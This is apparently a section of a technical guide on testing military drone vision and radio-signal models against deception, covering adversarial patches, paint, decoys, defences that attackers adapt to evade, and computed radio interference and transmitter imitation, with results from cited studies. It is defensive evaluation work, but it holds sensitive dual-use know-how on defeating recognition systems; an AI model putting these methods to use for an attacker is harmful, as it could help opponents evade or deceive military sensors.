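Researchers who have the weights can tailor an attack to one network and try it on clean images. A field opponent may have to guess the network, produce the attack physically and place it where the drone will see it. Suppose an attack with full access deceives a model on 90% of stored images. If that rate falls by a third, to 60%, when the attacker has only a similar network to work with, and then by half outdoors, the opponent succeeds 30% of the time. An owner who assumed a 90% success rate in the field might reject a useful model.

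Defenders of white-box testing reply that the higher figure is a prudent upper bound, because the model may not stay secret. *FlyTrap* first tests attacks with full knowledge of the drone's tracking model, on the grounds that an attacker can buy the same drone and reverse-engineer it, and then tests attacks without that knowledge. DARPA also describes earlier research as giving a large upper bound, but leaves open whether attacks reach it in practice.

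The reply is sound if the red team is good. A white-box result puts an upper bound on the success rate of only the attacks the team tried, and a hurried team with full access might report a 20% success rate against a model that a better team could deceive 90% of the time. Testing the model alone also does not bound the harm that a combination of attacks could do to the mission. For example, false alarms could keep the operator busy while a real vehicle goes unchecked.

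Which failure rate to use depends on the decision. When deciding whether to approve the quadrotor for use near a state opponent, the owner should assume the opponent has the weights and use the 80% failure rate from the printed-pattern example. An average may be more useful for comparing defences. If there is a one-in-four chance that the opponent has the weights, the expected failure rate is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 30%, or about 43%. Once a crew loses a drone in the opponent's territory, the owner should go back to 80% for every vehicle with the same model package.

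## Testing vision models against physical deception

An opponent can hide a truck from a drone's vision model with a net or paint, or set out an inflatable truck as a decoy. A more technically skilled opponent can use an adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to make the model miss objects, mislabel them or detect ones that aren't there. Most published experiments concern patches, and many use only stored images.

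### Why a small pattern can mislead a detector

A detector calculates each confidence score from thousands of pixel values. In a much simpler detector, the score could be a weighted sum of 400 pixels, each with a weight of either +w or −w. If somebody changes every pixel by e, up or down at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by √400 × e × w, or 20ew. If every change goes in the direction that lowers the score, it falls by 400ew, 20 times as much. Real networks are more complicated, but someone who knows the weights can still find changes that reinforce each other. A patch is confined to a small area, but its colours can differ from the original surface as much as its maker likes.

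Detectors also use an object's surroundings, so a patch can affect objects it does not cover. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports on-screen tests in which patches produced many false boxes within their own area. Some patches also stopped the model from detecting real vehicles nearby.

### What changes outdoors

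In a digital test, the network receives the pattern exactly as the computer calculated it. In a physical test, the printer cannot reproduce every colour, glare washes out part of the sheet, and movement blurs neighbouring pixels together. The camera then adjusts the brightness, sharpens edges and compresses the picture. When the camera points 30 degrees below the horizon, the shallowest angle in the quadrotor statement, a flat sheet on a car roof also looks only half as tall as it does from directly overhead at the same distance.

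Distance may be the biggest obstacle. Hartnett and colleagues filmed patches about 1.2 metres square, mostly from a height of 122 metres. Through the quadrotor's 60-degree lens, a patch at that distance would be about 17 pixels wide in an image 1,920 pixels wide. The digital originals were 160 or 320 pixels wide, so most of the detail would be lost. In one on-screen demonstration, shrinking either the patch or the background image to 89.5% of its size removed the effect.

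A short-range experiment shows the same trend. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 printed patches with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres. The detector's average precision rose from about 60% to 85% as the distance increased, and the patches were less effective in brighter light. All three distances are far below the quadrotor's minimum of 50 metres.

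### Hartnett and colleagues' desert test

Hartnett and colleagues attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN, an older type of detector, using patches they calculated with full access to the weights. The table shows the on-screen results for two versions, one trained further on aerial pictures of cars and the other on drone pictures of a military vehicle in the desert. Each cell gives strict mAP, then mean average recall, averaged over the same overlap requirements.

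| Pattern on the image | Aerial car model | Desert vehicle model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% / 62% | 71% / 77% |
| Small, random | 40% / 56% | 71% / 76% |
| Small, computed | 19% / 49% | 14% / 74% |
| Large, random | 27% / 38% | 71% / 76% |
| Large, computed | 0% / 1% | 2% / 73% |

The large computed patch nearly eliminated the desert model's mAP but barely reduced its recall. The model still returned a box for most vehicles, along with many false ones that ranked higher. An operator would have seen a screen full of false alarms rather than an empty one. With the aerial car model, the large patch also removed the correct boxes.

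The team then printed patches and recorded 22 drone videos of a Jeep driving around a property in California's Mojave Desert, with patches on the vehicle or on the ground. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. To check for a printing mistake, they photographed the patches close up with a phone, and these photos produced false detections. Patches inserted digitally into the desert footage also worked, which suggests the failure came from the change to physical conditions rather than from the new scenery.

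The paper concludes that such patches did not seem to be an immediate threat. That conclusion rests on one attack method, one location and a partly qualitative assessment. With one exception, the team did not prepare its patches for changes in scale, angle or light. An opponent who did might have been more effective.

### Where patches worked outdoors

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, had already obtained a different result at shorter distances. They knew the weights of their detector, a YOLOv3 model, and had filmed the test sites beforehand. They placed printed patterns on or around three cars and filmed them from a building at 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres.

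They measured the objectness score, the model's confidence that a box contains any object. Roof patches lowered the average score by 66 to 80% at the street site and by 25 to 79% at the car park. Strips laid around the cars lowered it by 57% in one case and 25% in the other. The car-park result varied widely by car, with the score falling most for the blue car in shade and least for the white car in sunlight. Three cars and two sites are too few to separate the effects of colour, light and position. The 1,084 car-park frames with patches amount to only 43 seconds of video.

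Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared patterns on the same kind of detector. Their paper, from June 2026, reports new on-screen results, but its outdoor scores and frame totals are identical to those of Du and colleagues, whom the outdoor results table cites. It therefore adds no independent outdoor evidence. These are its on-screen results at the street site:

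| Pattern | Reduction in objectness | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.2% |
| Roof, random | 29.1% | 20.0% |
| Roof, computed | 72.6% | 6.0% |
| Roof, computed with simulated weather | 53.8% | 4.1% |
| Around the car, random | 20.7% | 27.3% |
| Around the car, computed | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Around the car, computed with simulated weather | 79.4% | 4.9% |

The pattern around the car reduced objectness the most on screen, by 85.51%, whereas the roof pattern was stronger outdoors. This apparent reversal depends on the measure, because the roof pattern was already stronger on screen by mAP. Woo and Lee plausibly suggest that a roof patch does better outdoors because it stays aligned with the car, while small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disturb a pattern on the ground.

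The same disagreement affects the advice on weather. Woo and Lee conclude that adding simulated rain, snow and fog while calculating a patch does not necessarily improve it. The added weather made every patch weaker when measured by objectness, but stronger when measured by mAP, including on test images with simulated weather. This evidence is not enough for a red team to rule out patches prepared this way.

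Mission planners need to know whether the model still detects the vehicle, which objectness measures only indirectly. If the detection threshold is 0.3, a car whose objectness score falls from 0.96 to 0.48 is still detected. Du and colleagues also define a more useful measure, the normalised detection rate, which is the share of frames in which the model finds the patched car divided by the share in which it finds the same car without a patch.

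### The random-pattern control

A sheet on a car's roof hides part of the car, whatever is printed on it. In Woo and Lee's test, a random roof pattern lowered mAP from 56.2% to 20.0%, a drop 72% as large as the one the computed pattern caused. Computing the pattern made the attack more effective, but most of the loss came from covering the roof.

Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024), in *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, found a similar result with seven detectors small enough for drones. When they digitally covered 20% of each vehicle's bounding box, plain grey squares hid an average of 53% of the vehicles that the models had previously found, random patterns 55%, and computed patterns 84%. An opponent with a grey tarpaulin might therefore hide more than half as many vehicles as an expert could, although these tests were only digital.

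Du and colleagues used no random control outdoors, so their outdoor figures combine the effects of the sheet and the pattern. A red team should test a random pattern of the same size, material and position every time it tests a computed one, and preferably use several random patterns in case one is unusually effective. It should also alternate between computed and random patterns within each hour. If it tests all the computed patterns at noon and all the controls in the evening, the comparison partly measures the difference in light.

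### FlyTrap and drones that follow a person

*FlyTrap*, from the University of California, Irvine, measured how a pattern affects a drone's movement. The drones follow a person and adjust their distance to keep the person's bounding box the same size in the image, flying closer if the box shrinks. The researchers printed patterns on umbrellas to make the tracking model lock on to a small part of the umbrella, so that the drone would fly too close.

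The researchers tested their umbrellas on three commercial drones without knowing which vision models the drones used. Only one umbrella worked on all three, and each drone made ten flights with it. A DJI Mini 4 Pro that started 12 metres away came within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but never crashed. The DJI Neo crashed in six flights and the HoverAir X1 in eight. These two drones are lighter and normally follow at only about 2 metres. With so few flights, the 95% intervals for their crash rates are wide: 31 to 83% for the Neo and 49 to 94% for the HoverAir.

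The paper also reports success rates of up to 100% when the attacker has full knowledge of the model. For safety, a person carried the drone forward along the ground in those runs until the box returned to its original size, so flight control, wind and sudden braking could not affect the results. The runs started 6 to 12 metres away and counted as successful captures if the drone ended within 9 metres, so some met that condition from the start. Two specially designed patterns met a stricter standard, bringing the drone to within half a metre in every run.

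As a control, the researchers compared the patterns with printed pictures of the person being tracked in on-screen tests. The pattern that later worked on commercial drones scored 42.0% against the model it was designed for, while the photographs scored 46.3%. That pattern looks like a standing human. The commercial results list no flights with a photograph, so they do not show that a computed pattern was necessary. However, when the person and place changed, the photographs lost most of their effect and scored 12.6%, while the strongest computed patterns scored 34.0%.

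*FlyTrap* is consistent with the desert test because its umbrellas faced the drone from a few metres away, while the Jeep's patch was more than 100 metres away in most of the footage. A team whose drone follows people closely has more reason to test printed patterns than one whose drone searches for vehicles at 250 metres.

### Paint and decoys in the war in Ukraine

Russian crews have painted trucks with black and white stripes, apparently to confuse the recognition software on Ukrainian drones. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin explains that the stripes make a truck unlike the images the model was trained on. This deliberate distribution shift requires no knowledge of the model's weights. Humphreys expects any one design to work only briefly, because developers can retrain the model on pictures of striped trucks. The crews can then change the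 paint again, and a truck with a swirling pattern has already appeared.

Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026) quotes the outlet Defence Express, which expects the stripes to have little effect because human operators still choose the targets and might not even notice the stripes through a thermal camera. But RFE/RL reports that one person could oversee several drones and select objects that the software has marked. An operator who looks only at marked objects may overlook a truck that the model misses, even though any person would recognise it.

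Simple objects can also hide a target. In 2023, pictures showed Russian aircraft with tyres on their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many vision models had difficulty recognising such aircraft, but gave no error rates.

Decoys are meant to be mistaken for real targets. Večernji list's *VIDEO Neugodno iznenađenje* (2026) describes one success, a mock F-16 that a Russian drone destroyed at a Ukrainian airfield in January 2026. The drone's video showed drooping wings and an air intake of the wrong shape, and the Russian unit later acknowledged that the aircraft was fake. The decoy deceived the unit, but the article does not establish whether a vision model had any part in the decision to strike.

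Inflatable aircraft can cost only a few hundred dollars, according to El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026), and manufacturers advertise some decoys that imitate heat and radio signals. In November 2026, UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* described fake firing positions with uniformed dummies and mock machine guns. UNN adds that there are no reliable data on their effectiveness. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* argues for "good enough" decoys partly because weapons with automatic recognition are spreading, and an imperfect decoy can still make an opponent waste time or ammunition.

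These reports show what opponents use, but not how often it works. Photographs of striped trucks do not show how many drones missed them, and a unit is more likely to publish an enemy's mistake than its own.

### What a tester should try first

Hartnett and colleagues argue that a patch deserves attention as a threat only if it works at least about as well as simple camouflage or decoys. They did not test camouflage or decoys, but a red team easily could.

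| Method | What the opponent needs | Error to look for | What complicates the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | A few hours | Missed or mislabelled vehicle | A thermal camera may not show the paint |
| Nets and branches | A vehicle that can stand still | Missed vehicle | People may miss it too |
| Smoke | Smoke equipment and suitable wind | Missed vehicle or broken track | The cloud itself attracts attention |
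| Decoys | A model of the target, perhaps heated | Invented target | A decoy may look exactly like a real target |
| Computed pattern | Specialist skill and a copy of the model or a similar one | Missed, invented or mislabelled object | The effect may vanish with distance |

For the quadrotor, the team should start with paint and vehicles parked under trees, because the written statement requires the model to cope with both. It should test nets and decoys next, since an opponent can use them without knowing anything about the model. Smoke is harder to test because wind changes the cloud between passes. The team can use its earlier haze tests to choose a starting density.

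The team should test computed patterns last unless the drone flies close to its targets or the opponent may have captured one. The team can first try the patterns on stored images, at the size in pixels they would have from the air. If a good red team with full access cannot make a pattern work under those conditions, printing it is probably a waste of money. If a pattern works on screen, that justifies a flight test but does not show that the pattern will work in the air. A large exercise can cover many variants. Testers at the 2024 Robust Artificial Intelligence Test Event, for example, recorded 51 attacks.

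### How to score a deception test

Misses, invented objects and wrong labels need separate scores because they harm different missions. If paint makes the model label a truck as a car, the quadrotor still does its job of marking a vehicle for the operator, but a traffic survey that counts trucks fails. For invented objects, the team should count false alarms per hour and compare the rate with the limit of four in the quadrotor statement. It must also decide in advance how to count decoys. A box around an inflatable truck is a false alarm for the mission, even if nobody could tell from the image that the truck was fake.

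The length of each gap in detection matters as much as the share of missed frames. Suppose a tracker can continue for one second without a detection. If a pattern hides a vehicle in every other frame, the detector misses it in 50% of frames, but the track survives. If the pattern hides the vehicle for ten seconds and then leaves it visible for ten, the share of missed frames is the same, but the track breaks.

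This invented example compares 50 passes over the same car under each of three conditions.

| Result | Bare roof | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames in which the detector misses the car | 10% | 30% | 55% |
| Passes with a gap of more than one second | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| Passes in which the car never appears on the operator's screen | 2 | 6 | 14 |

The sheet with the computed pattern hides the car from the operator in 12 more passes than a bare roof does. The random sheet accounts for four of these, so only eight are due to the calculation. If the two patterns were equally effective, the computed one would still produce at least 14 of the 20 failures by chance about 4% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the calculation helps, but not a precise estimate of how much.

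Other methods also need suitable controls. For striped paint, the control is the same truck freshly painted in a single colour. For a decoy, it could be a covered frame of the same size that does not look like a vehicle. If the model detects both as vehicles, the decoy's resemblance to a vehicle was unnecessary.

### Training on attacks and removing patches

Adversarial training adds correctly labeled pictures of attacked vehicles to the training data. It does not slow the model down in flight, because the network stays the same size. Pathak and colleagues write that this training can greatly reduce the effect of attacks but often makes the model less accurate overall. The team should therefore repeat its tests on both ordinary images and the attack patterns that the red team withheld.

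Another defence is to look for the patch before running the detector. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, digitally placed 24 patches on vehicles in drone photographs. The vehicle detector's average F1 score fell from 0.55 to 0.38. A second network, trained to find patches, scored 0.68, so the patches were easier to detect than unpatched vehicles and may reveal the vehicles they are meant to hide.

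The patch finder was trained on only ten of the 24 designs. It detected most of the others but almost completely missed two black-and-white ones, with scores of 0.13 and 0.12. Van Etten suspects they differed too much from the training examples. One of them lowered the vehicle detector's score to 0.25, the lowest score for any patch in the collection. A patch finder can therefore give operators false reassurance about new designs. An opponent could also scatter patches without vehicles to waste the operator's time.

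Software can also try to repair the image. Pathak and colleagues trained a small network to fill in covered parts of vehicles without showing it any adversarial patches. It reduced the attacks' success by about 30% on average and added about 4% to the processing time. They excluded objects that covered less than 0.1% of the image, which is an area of about 2,070 pixels in a Full-HD frame. At 250 metres, the car in the quadrotor's image is only 30 pixels long, so the experiment does not show whether the repair would work on such a small object.

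Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences on pictures of people with patches. Without a defence, average precision was 30.7% across 11 detectors. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 76.5% and was among the faster ones. PAD reached 76.1% but took about 30 seconds per image. The defence that located patches most accurately did not protect the detector best, so testers should score defences on which objects the detector finds after the defence has been applied.

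The delay a defence adds limits which defences a small drone can use. The YOLO11s detector took about 41 milliseconds per frame on a Jetson Orin NX at 10 watts. The quadrotor must process 20 frames per second, or one every 50 milliseconds, which leaves 9 milliseconds for any defence. A defence that adds 4% to the processing time would take less than 2 milliseconds if that ratio held on the Jetson. PAD would fall 600 frames behind on each image.

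Two of the defences that Zheng and colleagues compare are certified, meaning they have a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee holds only under strict assumptions, including limits on the size and number of patches, so a team has to check whether the named opponent would stay within those limits.

### Adding sensors and checking over time

A thermal camera may detect an engine's heat through a visual disguise, but the benefit depends on how the software combines its output with the daylight camera's. Suppose paint reduces the daylight camera's recall to 30%, while the thermal camera still finds 80% of vehicles, and their errors are independent. Combined recall is 86% (1 − 0.7 × 0.2) if a detection by either camera is enough, but 24% (0.3 × 0.8) if both must agree. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms from unheated decoys, but it makes hiding easier because the opponent has to deceive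 only one camera. A second camera also adds weight, power use and processing time. Heated decoys may deceive both cameras, and a net may hide a vehicle from both, so the team should test the combination against those too.

Other defences look for changes over time that a real object is unlikely to make. *FlyTrap* tested one called PercepGuard, which raises an alarm if a tracked box stops moving like a person's. Another, VOGUES, compares the tracker with a separate detector and checks whether the person's posture changes plausibly. The table gives the average alarm rates across four tracking models.

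| Situation | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| Person without an umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Person with an ordinary umbrella | – | 66.3% |
| Attack by someone who ignores the defence | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Attack designed to avoid the defence | 2.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard looked useful against an attacker who did not try to evade it, but it nearly stopped working once the researchers designed the pattern to do so. The redesign did not weaken the attack on average. VOGUES still raised alarms, but more often for an ordinary umbrella than for the redesigned attack, so an operator would soon have reason to ignore its alarms.

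Zheng and colleagues also found that attackers who take a defence into account can bypass much of its protection. Defences that used complex models or random steps held up comparatively well. The red team should therefore test every defence twice, first with the old attacks and then with full knowledge of the defence and time to adapt the attacks to it. The second result matters most against an opponent who may capture a drone, because the defence is stored on the same computer as the model.

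### HEART and Armory

HEART is the red-team tool in the Pentagon's JATIC collection. It extends the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the open software library that Hartnett and colleagues used for their attacks. It also works with MAITE, so a team can run the same digital attacks on different detectors. Armory, which began in a DARPA research programme on defences against deception, runs a chosen combination of model, dataset, attack and defence under recorded settings, so another team can repeat the test.

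For the quadrotor, a team could use these tools to compare random and computed patterns on stored images, see whether a defence helps, and repeat the comparison after each retraining. The tests should use the quantized model the drone will run and the vehicle sizes and camera angles it will encounter. A defence with random steps needs several runs. Neither tool reproduces the effects of the printer, the weather or the operator, so the team still needs to test the strongest patterns in outdoor flights, alongside their random controls, paint, nets and decoys.

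## Testing radio-signal models against interference and imitation

An opponent can drown out a transmission with noise, make one radio look like another, or add a weak computed signal that changes a radio-signal model's answer. Ordinary changes, such as a different day or a new antenna, can reduce a model's accuracy just as much. Testers have to measure those losses before they can tell how much further an attack reduces accuracy.

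### Four tasks and their test data

Detection means deciding whether a stretch of radio spectrum contains a transmission. Classification determines the signal's modulation (the way the wave carries data) or its protocol, such as Wi-Fi or a drone's control link. Transmitter identification, or radio fingerprinting, attributes a signal to an individual radio by the slight distortions that manufacturing differences cause in the signal. Direction finding estimates which direction the signal comes from.

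A simple direction finder compares the phase of the wave at two antennas. If the antennas are half a wavelength apart, the phase difference is 180° × sin θ, where θ is the angle from straight ahead. A difference of 90° puts the transmitter 30° to one side. When the transmitter is almost straight ahead, a phase error of 10° shifts the estimate by 3.2°, or 56 metres at a distance of one kilometre. The vehicle's frame reflects radio waves and can cause such errors, so testers should measure the errors with the antennas mounted on the vehicle.

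Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, used RadioML 2016.10a, a public set of 220,000 simulated signals with 11 modulation types. Boegner, Gulati and colleagues (2022), in *Large Scale Radio Frequency Signal Classification*, considered existing datasets too uniform to predict real-world performance. They introduced Sig53, a set of 5 million simulated signals in 53 classes, and TorchSig, the open toolkit that generates it.

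Both datasets contain signals that have already been isolated. A receiver in the field first has to find each signal in time and frequency. *Large Scale Radio Frequency Wideband Signal Detection & Recognition* (2022) introduced the WBSig53 dataset for this task. If a detector finds 90% of signals and a classifier names 90% of those correctly, together they correctly identify only 81% of all signals.

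Simulated signals also lack the quirks of real radios. *Factorized Disentangled Representation Learning for Interpretable Radio Frequency Fingerprint* (2025) uses recordings of 25 of TorchSig's modulation types sent through seven real transmitters. Because the signals travelled over cables, the recordings contain real hardware distortions but no effects of reflections or movement, and no signals from other users.

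### Accuracy and signal-to-noise ratio

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels is 10 × log₁₀(signal power / noise power). At 20 dB the signal has 100 times the power of the noise, and at 0 dB their powers are equal.

*Curated Wireless Datasets for Aerial Network Research* (2025) describes a classifier that identified drones correctly 96.3% of the time at a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 dB and did worse as the ratio fell. In open space, doubling the distance cuts the received power to a quarter, which lowers the ratio by 6 dB. If a drone's receiver picks up a transmitter at 25 dB from 200 metres away, the ratio would be 19 dB at 400 metres and 1 dB at 3.2 kilometres. The 96.3% score would then apply only within about 200 metres. The classifier's tests also included no interference from other transmitters.

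Accuracy averaged over all noise levels doesn't show how well a model performs at any one of them. The RadioML dataset has signals at 20 signal-to-noise ratios, from −20 to 18 dB. A model that scores 90% at the ten ratios from 0 dB up, and guesses among the 11 modulation types at the other ten, averages just under 50%. Testers should report accuracy separately at each ratio.

### Why radio-signal models age

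New waveforms can cause a detector to miss a whole class of drones. *Compact convolutional neural networks for AI-based drone detection system* (2026) describes a small network that looks for the video signals of first-person-view drones. The way these drones transmit video produces regular horizontal and vertical lines in the network's input images. A drone that sends video in another format may not produce these lines. A manufacturer's firmware update could similarly change the control link on thousands of drones at once.

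The vehicle can also interfere with its own receiver. Its video transmitter may send one watt right beside a receiver that must detect a signal a trillion times weaker. If the vehicle's electronics raise the noise by 6 dB, every distance in the example above halves. Testers can measure this loss by recording the same distant transmitter with the motors and video link off, then on. Crowded spectrum can shorten the distances too, and in a town it also produces overlapping signals that may be absent from the training data.

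Replacing the receiver changes the data too, because every receiver adds its own distortions. *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a small variation in the receiver can reduce accuracy by about 20%. The paper proposes recording one transmitter with both the old and the new receiver, then training a small network to convert between them. The method identified more than 90% of signals correctly when the signal was 250 times as strong as the noise (24 dB), but only in a simulation with 12 transmitters and three receivers.

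### Identifying transmitters on another day or in another place

If radio A is always by the window during training and radio B is always by the door, a model can tell them apart by how their signals reflect off the walls. *On a General Theoretical Framework for Radio Frequency Fingerprint-Based Authentication* (2026) warns that such a model may appear to recognise devices when it has learned only their surroundings.

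A model that identifies transmitters by their radio signals can lose almost all its accuracy when the signals' reflections change. In *Wireless Fingerprinting via Deep Learning* (2020), a network trained on one day's signals was 98% accurate on that day and 5.8% accurate on another, with the reflections simulated in software. Adding varied simulated reflections to the training data raised the second figure to 47.8%.

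In *TrustAgent-RFF*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained six types of network on each of five sets of recorded signals and tested them under new conditions, where accuracy fell by an average of 38.7 percentage points. The table gives averages over the six networks, followed by the share of errors among answers with a confidence of at least 0.9.

| Dataset | Transmitters | What changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors among confident answers |
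|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORACLE | 12 | Distance | 88% | 13% | 83.9% |
| WiSig | 120 | Day | 90% | 45% | 45.4% |
| Bluetooth | 18 | Place | 95% | 61% | 13.7% |
| LoRa | 25 | Day | 52% | 18% | 51.9% |
| NetSTAR | 20 | Day | 49% | 44% | 3.0% |

On ORACLE, the networks' accuracy at new distances was little better than the 8% expected from random guessing among 12 devices. Each answer used only 256 samples, a fraction of a millisecond of signal at common sampling rates. Combining many answers would remove some random errors, but not errors that the new distance causes in every sample.

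Restarting a radio can also lower a model's accuracy, even without radio reflections. AlHazbi, Sciancalepore and Oligeri (2023), in *The Day-After-Tomorrow*, ruled out reflections by connecting six transmitters to a receiver by cable, one at a time. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 50% when the researchers restarted the radios between the training and test recordings. In a more realistic test, converting the samples into images raised accuracy from about 45% to 85%. Drones are switched on before every flight, so a test without a restart between recordings would overstate accuracy.

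A team can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time, first restarting the radios, then recording on another day, in another place and with another receiver. If accuracy drops sharply after the restart alone, training on more places will probably not fix it.

Randomly splitting recording segments between training and test data can hide all of these losses. In *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, Shulman (2026) tested a model that distinguishes two types of drone, using eight continuous recordings from the public DroneRF dataset. The model's F1 score, averaged over both types, was 0.74 when segments of the same recording appeared in both training and test data. It fell to 0.46, no better than guessing, when Shulman withheld whole recordings from training. In a simulated task where no method could exceed about 65% on new recordings, a random split gave a score of 99.5%.

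### Recognising an unknown signal

A classifier with a fixed list of signal types must also be able to mark a signal as unknown, for example by using Al-Jarrah and Alsusa's distance score. To test this, a team leaves whole signal types out of the training data. It uses some of them to set the limit beyond which a signal counts as unknown, and keeps others for the final test. These should include close relatives of known signals, such as the signal from a newer drone by the same manufacturer, which are much harder to reject than a radar pulse.

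The limit determines how many known signals the model wrongly flags as unknown and how many unknown ones it misses. Shulman gives a formula for drone detection that also fits this case, provided the scores of both groups form bell curves of equal width σ with centres a distance Δ apart:

share of unknown signals flagged = Φ(Φ⁻¹(share of known signals flagged) + Δ/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The next table uses Δ/σ = 3 and assumes that 3,600 known signals arrive every hour.

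| Known signals wrongly flagged | False flags per hour | Unknown signals flagged | Unknown signals missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 360 | 96% | 4% |
| 1% | 36 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3.6 | 46% | 54% |

All three rows describe the same model. Researchers often summarise such a curve by the area under it, which is 0.98 here out of a possible 1. Even with a score this high, an operator who can check only four false flags an hour would miss more than half of the unknown signals.

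The same gap appears in real data. On DroneRF, Shulman's drone detector had an area under the curve of 0.98 but found only 72% of the drone segments at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The detection rate had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across test rounds. Even 72% may be too high, because the dataset has only one recording without a drone, and parts of it had to appear in both the training and test data.

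The model can also decline to name a known transmitter when the evidence is weak. Liu and colleagues added four checks, including whether small changes to the signal alter the answer and whether the signal resembles earlier ones from the same device. The checks reduced errors among confident answers from 39.6% to 32.4% on average over the five datasets. On Bluetooth, errors fell from 13.7% to 3.7%, but the system kept only a fifth of the confident answers, discarding about 67 correct ones for every 13 wrong ones. On ORACLE, it discarded almost half, and 83.2% of those it kept were wrong. These tests used only transmitters on the model's list, so they did not measure how well the checks would reject an unknown transmitter.

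### Computed signals and plain noise

The radio counterpart of an adversarial patch is a weak signal computed to change the model's answer. As with a patch, the test needs a random control, here plain noise of the same power (simple jamming).

In 2018, Sadeghi and Larsson compared a computed attack signal with plain noise of equal power. A single attack signal, reused for every input, halved a modulation classifier's accuracy at a tenth of the original signal's power (−10 dB). The noise did much less damage. The attack worked almost as well when the researchers computed it on a different network and shifted it randomly in time. Whether a defender could notice it depends on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). At an SNR of 10 dB, the attack signal is only as strong as the background noise, but at 20 dB it is ten times as strong.

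Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, measured how much less power an attacker needs with computed interference than with plain noise. An attacker with full knowledge of the network could push its accuracy below random guessing at −10 dB. Plain noise needed 8 dB more, or about six times the power, for the same effect. An opponent with a stronger transmitter could therefore use plain noise instead, although the jamming would be easier to notice. They also found that networks with longer inputs were more accurate on clean signals but less accurate under strong attacks.

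Transmitter identification is also vulnerable. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked a system that distinguished ten LoRa radios, a low-power type used for sensors. Their computed signal made the system misidentify 81.7% of packets, even when the radios, network and recording days differed from those used to compute it. In tests where the attacker had full knowledge of the system, plain noise of the same power had almost no effect. The reusable signal's success rate levelled off at 90% because the system then attributed every packet to the same radio, which was still correct for one radio in ten. An operator would soon notice that only one radio seemed to be transmitting.

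### From the data file to the air

In all of these experiments, the researchers added the attack directly to the model's input data, which an opponent could do only after breaking into the receiver. Flowers and colleagues distinguish this from two ways of attacking over the air.

| Where the attack enters | What the opponent cannot control |
|---|---|
| The model's input data | Very little, once inside the receiver |
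| The opponent's own transmission | Noise, small frequency errors and where the receiver cuts the signal into frames |
| A separate transmitter | All of these, plus the timing and relative strength of the two signals |

An opponent who alters its transmission to evade recognition must keep it readable for its own side. In simulations with a strong signal, Flowers and colleagues reduced recognition of one simple modulation to almost zero without noticeably more transmission errors. At an SNR of 10 dB, a weaker attack required about 2 dB more transmit power to keep the link equally reliable. Background noise also disrupted some attacks. For one example signal, noise half as strong as the attack restored the correct classification on average, but this did not work for every signal.

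*Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) reports tests of attacks in a related field, where models recognise human activities from changes in Wi-Fi signals. Restricting the attacks to physically realistic changes lowered their average success rate from 59% to 30% on one dataset and from 72% to 21% on another.

Attacks transmitted over the air can still work very well at short range. In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) tried to hide a DJI Mavic 2 Zoom from five detectors that examine spectrograms. They used a separate transmitter to send a signal computed to fool the detectors, with the drone 3, 5 or 7 metres from the receiver. The detectors missed at most 9.6% of the drone's signals without the attack. With it, they missed at least 99.5% in 11 of the 15 combinations of detector and distance, and between 71.5% and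 90.7% in the other four. The detectors still found most signals from three other drones.

The same attack had looked weaker on stored data, where it left the detectors with an average precision of 0.23 to 0.54. The choice of measure may explain much of the difference. The live test counted every box with a confidence below 0.4 as a miss, whereas average precision gives some credit for correct low-confidence boxes. The attack method also did not work equally well for every drone. Against an attack designed for the Mavic Pro, two of the five detectors kept an average precision of at least 0.90 on stored data.

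Gazit and colleagues worked in an office with idle drones, and the target stayed on a known channel. Plain noise had no effect in tests on stored data, but they report no live test with noise of equal power. Their result shows that a computed signal can still work when sent over a real radio path, but it gives no success rate for a flying drone a kilometre away, where the signal is weaker and the channel and timing keep changing.

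### Imitating another transmitter

An opponent may want the model to mistake the opponent's radio for a particular friendly one. Replaying a recording of the friendly radio works imperfectly, because the replaying radio adds its own distortions. *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of over 95% for a more elaborate imitation, but in a simulation where the attacker had a helper with a second receiver and a copy of the victim's classifier.

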